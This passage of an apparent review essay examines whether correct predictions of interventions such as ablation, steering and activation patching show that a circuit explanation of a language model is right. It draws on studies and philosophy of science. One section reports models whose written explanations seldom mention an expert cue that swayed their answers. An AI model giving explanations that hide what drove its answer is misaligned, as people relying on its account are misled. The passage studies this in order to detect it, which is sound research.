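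This result would refute a claim that the neurons carry out the general step of finding an intermediate answer, but it is expected if they represent something about *The Lion King*. Even the narrower claim is uncertain, because copying in activations from the full question about another subject also cut the lead by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba". The experiment is also small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group for each.

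### From finding a part to changing the answer

People often look for circuits because they want to control a model, but the place where a behaviour seems to happen may not be the best place to intervene. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a model stores a fact did not predict which weights to edit to change it. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, asked whether the same problem affects steering, in which researchers push a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs.

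The researchers studied sign errors in mathematics, where a model does all its arithmetic correctly but gets the wrong answer because it writes "−" instead of "+". They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's logit.

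To find where the models choose the sign, they converted the residual stream after every layer into logits and looked for the layer with the largest lead. In all ten combinations of model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for between 70% and 100% of the errors with a clear lead. They then named a few late MLP layers in each model that contributed strongly to the lead.

For steering, they took the output weights for "−" and subtracted those for "+", which gives a direction d of length 1. At the named layers they changed the layer's output h to

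h − α(h · d)d

where α is the strength. At α = 1 this removes whatever the layer writes along d. At α = 3 it reverses that part and doubles its size.

In single-layer tests, the effect on the lead was easy to predict from one strength to the next. In Llama-3.3-70B's last layer, strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 changed the lead by −0.46, −0.91 and −1.83 on average, so doubling the strength roughly doubled the effect. This is unsurprising because only the final normalisation comes between this layer and the logits, and the direction comes from the output weights. The lead's sign flipped in 5, 13 and 32 of 204 cases, a less regular pattern, because a sign flips only when the change exceeds that case's original lead.

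Averages can also hide opposite effects. In Qwen-2.5-72B, removing the direction at layer 78 lowered the lead by an average of only 0.07 across all errors, but by 1.6 on the held-out errors where the model had written a minus. A forecast for errors in general would have missed this larger drop.

### Predictions with a pass mark set in advance

Agarwal and colleagues divided their material into 1,000 cases for discovery and 2,253 held-out cases. Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, before running each model on its held-out cases, they saved a public, dated record of the layers, the direction and six predictions. Nearly every prediction had a pass mark. In outline, the predictions were:

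1. The wrong sign takes the lead late in the network.
2. The named layers push towards the sign that the model writes.
3. The direction separates cases with a minus from cases with a plus.
4. Removing the direction, or ablating the named layers, lowers the lead on errors.
5. The same signal affects correct answers in a stated way.
6. Steering flips errors, while a random push of the same size does nothing.

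The details of the predictions varied between models. For Phi-4-14B, the fourth to sixth predictions were that the interventions would have almost no effect. The table shows how many predictions each model met and the result of the sixth on determinants at α = 3.

| Model | Predictions met | Pass mark for steering | Signs flipped | Average change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 of 5 | At least 5% flip | 18 of 66 (27.3%) | −3.33 |
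| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 of 6 | At least 20% flip | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | −5.54 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 of 6 | At most 10% flip | 6 of 145 (4.1%) | −8.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 of 6 | Lead falls, and further at each strength | 71 of 163 (43.6%) | −7.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 of 6 | Lead falls, and further at each strength | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | −8.14 |

In total, 23 of the 29 scored predictions passed. Gemma has only five scored predictions because the researchers withdrew one pass mark before measuring anything. They added Llama's steering prediction after saving the plan for Llama and label it exploratory, so the strictest count excludes it and is 22 of 28.

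Recording predictions in advance stops researchers from choosing the layer, the strength or the standard of success after they know the results. For Gemma, the plan named layers 55 and 58, but layers 58 and 60 were the strongest on the held-out cases. Without a recorded plan, researchers could easily have reported only the better pair. Agarwal and colleagues scored the original pair and recorded four shortfalls. For example, ablating the layers together lowered the lead by 1.24, short of the 1.5 needed to pass.

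However, the paper is inconsistent on this point. One appendix describes layers 58 and 60 as the frozen pair, and the 18 flips in the scorecard match the count that appendix gives for steering those two layers. Gemma's only success may therefore have come from layers that weren't in its plan.

A pass mark can also be easy to meet even if it was recorded in a plan. A flip rate of 7% would have met the mark both for Gemma, where steering was predicted to work, and for Phi, where it was predicted not to. For Llama and Qwen, the effect only had to go in the right direction and follow a steady trend. None of the steering predictions gave an expected effect size with upper and lower bounds.

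The researchers also judged similar results differently. In Qwen, the effect at the named layers was the opposite of the third prediction, and they counted this as a miss. The same happened at Gemma's strongest layers, but they called it a near-miss. They also used the discovery cases to set the pass marks, so many of the predictions were probably about familiar interventions on new problems. The experiment is therefore a strong test of whether predictions hold on held-out prompts, but a weaker test for held-out interventions.

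### Does Phi's resistance refute the circuit?

Phi's results are the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Its errors peaked late more consistently than any other model's, at 97% on determinants and 100% on integration, but steering flipped only about 4% of them. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted, before seeing the held-out results, that steering would flip few of Phi's signs.

But steering did move Phi's logit difference in the direction the account implies. The lead fell by 8.04 on average, a larger drop than in Gemma, Mistral or Llama. The answers stayed the same because Phi's lead on held-out determinant errors averaged 19.5 before the intervention. The failure to flip signs limits what the circuit can be used for, and predicting answers would also require knowing the size of the lead.

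A more damaging result is that ablating the five layers identified in Phi lowered the lead on held-out determinant errors by just 0.19, while ablating random sets of five layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. This counts against the claim that Phi depends on those particular layers to write the sign. It doesn't contradict the finding that the lead peaks late, because that finding comes from reading the residual stream, which gives little evidence about which layers are necessary. Phi was therefore "well localised" only in a loose sense, which makes its resistance less surprising.

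Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the type of layer predicts whether steering works. Layers that push towards a minus sign whatever the model is writing should be easy to steer, while those that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen should be hard to steer. Their own results don't fit this well, because they describe Llama as the clearest amplifier, yet steering flipped 13 of its 14 held-out minus errors in integration by parts.

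In tests on correct determinant answers, steering Llama at α = 3 broke 131 of 138 minus signs and none of 72 plus signs. The intervention removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong, as its construction would suggest. This makes it poorly suited to repairing mistakes, but it supports the claim that the steering direction carries the sign.

The Mistral result is harder to reconcile with that claim. Removing a push towards minus shouldn't turn a correct plus into a minus, but in Mistral it did in 42 of 53 cases. A random push of the same size changed no correct answers, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The prediction had the wrong sign on the same task and at the same layers where steering had flipped more than half of the held-out errors.

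## Does a correct prediction show that the mechanism is right?

A correct prediction doesn't prove that a circuit is right. It supports the circuit only to the extent that rival explanations made the result less likely. Suppose a researcher thinks two accounts of an attention head are equally likely, and the first gives a 90% chance that ablating the head will lower the score. If the second gives a 10% chance, seeing the score drop should move her odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the first. If the second also gives 90%, the drop doesn't help her choose between them.

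### Why explanations should predict interventions

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that to explain something is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because moving the needle by hand won't change the weather. On this view, a circuit that correctly predicts the effects of interventions does at least part of what an explanation should do. Woodward doesn't require an explanation to hold under every intervention. The rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it explains the spring's length, although it fails once the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring. Similarly, a circuit can be a good explanation within a stated family of interventions.

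Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes mutual manipulability as the test for whether a part of a system belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part must change the behaviour of the whole, and making the whole perform the behaviour must change the part. For example, neuroscientists can damage a brain region and see whether a rat gets lost in a maze, and they can also put a healthy rat in the maze and see whether the region becomes active.

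Ablations test only whether changing a part of the network changes its behaviour. It is also worth checking whether the part responds when the behaviour changes. In Qwen3-0.6B, for example, 12 neurons mattered for questions about capital cities under zero ablation, but their outputs barely changed from one capital to another, so there was little sign that they responded to the content of the question. Critics of Craver's condition point out that a researcher can only start the behaviour by changing the input, and the new input may change the part directly. A response in the part is therefore weaker evidence than the effect of an ablation.

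### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

Philosophers distinguish predicting a result from accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit a known result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, lists Leibniz, Whewell, Popper and Kuhn among its supporters and Mill and Keynes among its opponents. One argument for predictivism appeals to the fact that people object when a scientist passes off a result she already had as a prediction. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, suggests that she seems to be claiming more support for her theory than she has. That would make sense only if accommodation gives less support than prediction.

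The dispute depends partly on what "prediction" means. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers counted a result as predicted if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. Many later writers instead count a result as predicted if nobody used it to construct the theory. The definition of a held-out intervention follows this later usage, so the effects of ablating IOI heads, which have been public since 2022, can still test a circuit that a program found without using them.

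Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference between predicting results and accommodating known ones to overfitting. Suppose 32 circuits are equally faithful, and each one predicts the direction of five joint ablations by independent coin tosses. A circuit chosen in advance has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If the researcher runs the ablations first and then looks for a circuit that fits all five, the chance of finding at least one is about 64%. Five correct results are therefore much weaker evidence for a circuit chosen after the ablations.

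Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting. If so, predicting a result in advance adds nothing when the researcher had no freedom to fit it. For example, a researcher who fixes EAP's settings beforehand gets the same estimate whether she calculates it before or after running the ablation. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, likewise denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. But readers usually can't see how many circuits a researcher tried, so a dated public forecast is still useful evidence that she didn't choose the circuit to fit the result.

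Recording a prediction in advance doesn't help distinguish an explanation from a rival that would have made the same prediction.

### Forecasting without a mechanism

A forecaster can predict the effects of interventions well without any account of how the model works. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* gives an example with an artificial system of 24 parts whose roles its designer had fixed. Some parts came in redundant (OR-like) pairs and others in complementary (AND-like) pairs. The forecaster, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, received the effects of removing each part alone and each of up to 56 of the 276 possible pairs. It then predicted the effects of removing other pairs.

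Across 30 versions of the system, the average Spearman correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.63 when the trees were trained on four pairs to 0.88 when they were trained on 56. That is higher than the 0.72 for attribution graphs in the tests by Ameisen and colleagues, although this system was far simpler than a language model. Yet the trees use only general descriptions of the parts, such as how similar their connections are, and contain no account of what the parts compute.

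The trees also misjudged how some parts interact. In a related experiment on 20 versions, they predicted the right sign for the interaction in 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but in only 18% of complementary pairs. Adding up the single effects, which ignores interactions, gave better forecasts overall because most pairs hardly interacted. Its average error was 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the trees. On test pairs chosen because they do interact, the additive forecast did worse, with an error of 0.054 compared with 0.028 for the trees.

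On Woodward's view, the trees could count as a shallow explanation, since we can use them to answer some questions about interventions. But a circuit explanation should also let us predict what happens inside the model. If the IOI account is right, ablating the duplicate-token heads should weaken the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so that the name movers attend more to "John" and the logit difference falls. Trees trained only on the final output predict neither the weaker signal nor the change in attention. A test that includes these intermediate steps is therefore harder to pass without a mechanism, although someone could still train a separate forecaster for each step.

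### Forecasting without using the explanation

A person or a language model may make accurate forecasts for reasons other than the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied a common test in which a language model, the simulator, reads an explanation of a text classifier and then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. They chose the texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

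On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they had only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers. That required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, apparently because the same texts were hard for both. Adding explanations helped three of the four simulators only slightly and didn't help the fourth. In one comparison, the task was to identify dentists, physicians and surgeons from their biographies. One explanation associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another counted "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both explanations led to the same average score, 0.712.

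An earlier version of the test replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent this. Poché and colleagues then wrote a trivial explanation that only revealed which name each label stood for. It beat every other explanation of the same type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so larger models might make better use of explanations. The test also changed the classifier's input, not its activations, and a simulator is less likely to be able to predict the effect of ablating a particular head without an explanation. But a simulator can use shortcuts when predicting ablations too, such as always predicting a drop.

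*Predictive Credit* uses two controls that would reveal such shortcuts, forecasters with no explanation and forecasters with a false one. Testing cases where general knowledge gives the wrong answer also helps. For example, someone who always predicts that ablation will cause a drop would get the sign wrong for a negative name mover.

### Two sets of heads that pass the same test

Two explanations can also make the same correct predictions for every intervention in a family. Researchers already knew this from small networks where they could check every candidate circuit. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar problem in Mamba-2, a language model that doesn't use attention. Mamba models keep a running summary of the text they have read, called the state, and a gate controls how strongly each token overwrites it. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head share one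 gate, which tends to open especially wide at boundaries, such as the start of the text or a new line.

Jiang and Zhang used the gates to select two sets of heads. The "specialists" were the heads whose gates responded to the start of the text but not to other kinds of boundary. The other set had the same number of heads, chosen only for strong activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 were in both. Jiang and Zhang silenced each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats, minus the increase from silencing random sets of the same size. A negative number means that silencing the chosen heads did less damage than silencing random ones.

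| Model and tokens predicted | Specialists | Strongly active heads | Specialists, without shared heads | Strongly active heads, without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight tokens | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight tokens | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

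The prediction of unusual damage holds in all four rows for both the specialists and the strongly active heads, so a researcher who tested only the specialists might have called them the circuit. The results for the two sets differ when the shared heads are left working. In the smaller model, ablating the strongly active heads still does more damage than ablating random heads, while ablating the specialists does less. On the first eight tokens in the larger model, only ablating the specialists still does more damage than ablating random heads. Jiang and Zhang recommend this check whenever someone locates a circuit with a single probe in a model whose gates are shared in this way, since it takes only two more ablations.

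Even without this check, predicting the size of the damage would have distinguished the two sets in the smaller model, because it differs about fourfold between them. Both sets are also only lists of heads. An account of how the heads are connected would imply more predictions, so it would be easier to distinguish from competing explanations.

The gates may not be the reason these heads matter. When Jiang and Zhang changed the signal controlling the specialists' gates, the loss moved by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats when they blocked the same heads' output. In Mamba-2, the change to the gates was the milder intervention because it left a fixed part of each gate's setting in place. Still, the large effect of blocking the heads' output doesn't support the claim that they work through the gate signal Jiang and Zhang used to select them.

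### Choosing an intervention on which the accounts disagree

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose searching for such disagreements as a general principle. They distinguish a part's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). A single ablation may show that a part is relevant but fit several accounts of its role. So they advise researchers to state the operation they think the part performs, then work out where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

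One example comes from research on mice that plan a movement during a short delay. Neurons on both sides of the brain are active during the delay, and this activity predicts the coming movement. Each side might maintain the activity alone, the two sides might maintain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Together, these results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and use it to restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from.

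One account of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit is that they carry information about which name is repeated. A rival account is that they supply a constant signal that later heads need to work. Under both accounts, setting the heads to zero should lower the logit difference. But only under the first should the model's preference change when the heads' activations are replaced with those from a prompt in which the names have swapped places. Wang and colleagues tried this and the preference did change, which is strong evidence against the constant signal account.

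Hu and colleagues support their proposal with examples from neuroscience and earlier interpretability work, but they don't test it in a new experiment. The proposal also depends on someone thinking of the right rival explanation, because an intervention that distinguishes between two explanations may not rule out a third that nobody has considered.

### States the model never enters

Interventions can also create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can make a swap succeed for a misleading reason. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, u and w, and the output is 2w. On ordinary prompts, u is 1 if the answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", while w is always 0. The output therefore ignores u, and nothing in this layer affects the answer. A researcher now swaps only the sum u + w between two prompts and leaves the difference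 u − w as it was:

| | u | w | u + w | u − w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" prompt | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Mary" prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "John" prompt with the sum from "Mary" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The swap changes the output, as it would if the sum carried the answer. But it does so by activating w, a pathway that is dormant on ordinary prompts. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and called the result an interpretability illusion.

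Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some reasonable explanations also meet the definition of an illusion. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. Both sides agreed that the examples were useful.

In the toy example, the prediction about the swap was correct, but it would be a mistake to infer that the model uses the sum on ordinary prompts. Swapping the whole layer can help detect this mistake. Here, that swap changes nothing because w is 0 in both runs. If swapping part of a layer has a large effect and swapping the whole layer has almost none, a dormant pathway is a likely reason. Using activations from real prompts doesn't prevent the problem, because the swapped sum came from a real prompt and the swap still produced a combination of activations that no prompt produces.

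Brain research has a similar difficulty. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches, which stop singing normally as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it. The explanation is that suddenly silencing the region disturbs others that depend on it, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much the bird needs the region to sing.

Some pathways that become active only after an intervention are real mechanisms, though. In GPT-2 small, some of the backup name movers do little until the name movers are removed, but they are part of how the model responds to damage. A prediction that includes them can be correct about damaged runs without describing normal ones, so it helps to specify which kind of run a circuit is meant to explain.

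### The right result for the wrong reason

An intervention may have its predicted effect for reasons unrelated to the information that the altered part supposedly carries. *What Would Falsify It?* tests for this in models that answer a multiple-choice question and then explain their answer. A sentence in the question said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue increased how often the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations seldom mentioned the cue. The researcher wanted to know whether the models still use the cue internally when they write the explanation.

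In one experiment, the researcher copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the model's output by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the cue, so the first result is little evidence that the explanation depends on the cue.

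In another experiment, the researcher found a direction in Llama-3.2-3B that showed almost perfectly which option the cue had named. Erasing it changed the output only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did, but clearly more than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. Many studies would have stopped there, but the researcher also fitted a new direction in the same way after scrambling the labels, so that the fitting procedure couldn't learn which cue went with which prompt. Erasing this new direction produced 61% to 76% of the effect of erasing the first one.

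Both directions removed similar amounts from the activations, so the size of the changes can't explain this result. Scrambling also altered which pairs of options appeared together in the fitting data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cue perfectly. It still shows that the fitting procedure alone could account for most of the effect.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the study's standard on one measure, but there the intervention made a change about 3 times as large as the scrambled control's and about 12 times as large as the random control's. Controls therefore need to match the intervention in the size of the change they make, as well as in the length of the direction.

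"Patching these heads will change the answer" is a weak prediction about a circuit, because foreign activations might change the answer just by disrupting the model. A better prediction specifies how the answer should depend on the prompt the activations come from. If the heads carry the repeated name, activations from a prompt that repeats "Mary" should push the answer towards "John", and activations from a prompt that repeats "John" should not. General disruption wouldn't produce this difference between the two prompts.

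### When is a prediction good enough to act on?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim needs to be falsifiable and reproducible before anyone acts on it, but in their view only prediction shows which action is justified.

Their example is a model that translates from English into Spanish and must make "the doctor" masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that becomes active for doctors and makes the translation masculine may be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to information that the person is male, which would be harmless. Both interpretations fit the training data equally well, however often researchers repeat the experiment.

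A sentence about a male teacher would distinguish the two interpretations, because only the second predicts that the neuron will be active. If the neuron responds to the profession, suppressing it might reduce the bias, but if it responds to the person's sex, suppressing it could make correct translations about men wrong.

Lee and colleagues rate sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models (which make their predictions from concepts that people have specified), attention maps and probes against their three standards, and none meets all three. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, several are marked "maybe", and none covers circuits.

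People can sometimes act on a prediction without knowing the right mechanism. Someone who wants to suppress a neuron only needs to know what suppressing it will do in the situations where the model will be used, and a statistical forecaster tested in those situations might be enough. The mechanism matters more when the model will face inputs or changes that nobody can test in advance, because the forecast then can't rely on similar past cases.

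### What does a failed prediction refute?

A failed prediction doesn't necessarily refute the circuit either. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a theory yields predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failure shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. To predict the effect of ablating an attention head, a researcher also has to assume that the replacement value removes the right information, that other heads won't compensate, and that the metric captures the behaviour.

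Astronomy provides an example of each outcome. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where another planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the orbit.

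Wang and colleagues found that ablating the name movers had little effect and attributed this to compensation by other heads, an explanation that others could test. When Gong and colleagues later froze these backup name movers, the extra damage was about twice the average for random heads. The backups therefore resemble Neptune, which was proposed to explain an anomaly and then observed. If freezing them had done no more damage than freezing random heads, the explanation would have looked more like Vulcan, which was also proposed to explain an anomaly but was never found.

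The five layers that Agarwal and colleagues identified in Phi-4-14B are harder to defend. Ablating them changed the wrong sign's lead far less than ablating random sets of five layers. Someone could again attribute this to compensation, but the model could have compensated for the random sets too. They would have to explain why it compensates so much better for these five layers, and then predict something new, such as which other layers take over.

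In other cases, the failure may come from the method used to locate the information. For example, Mueller and colleagues failed to find the carry digit in Gemma-2, which was evidence against the locations they tested but weaker evidence against the algorithm.

*What Would Falsify It?* applies a similar rule to all its negative results, concluding only that dependence on the cue is "not established", because the model might use the cue through a pathway that no experiment tested. That caution suits a broad claim such as "the model uses the cue somewhere", but it would be too lenient for a claim that names particular heads, positions and effects. If ablating those heads at those positions reliably changes nothing, and checks find no compensation or fault in the intervention, the claim that the model needs them is wrong. A specific circuit is therefore easier to refute than a vague one, and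 it gains more support when its predictions succeed.
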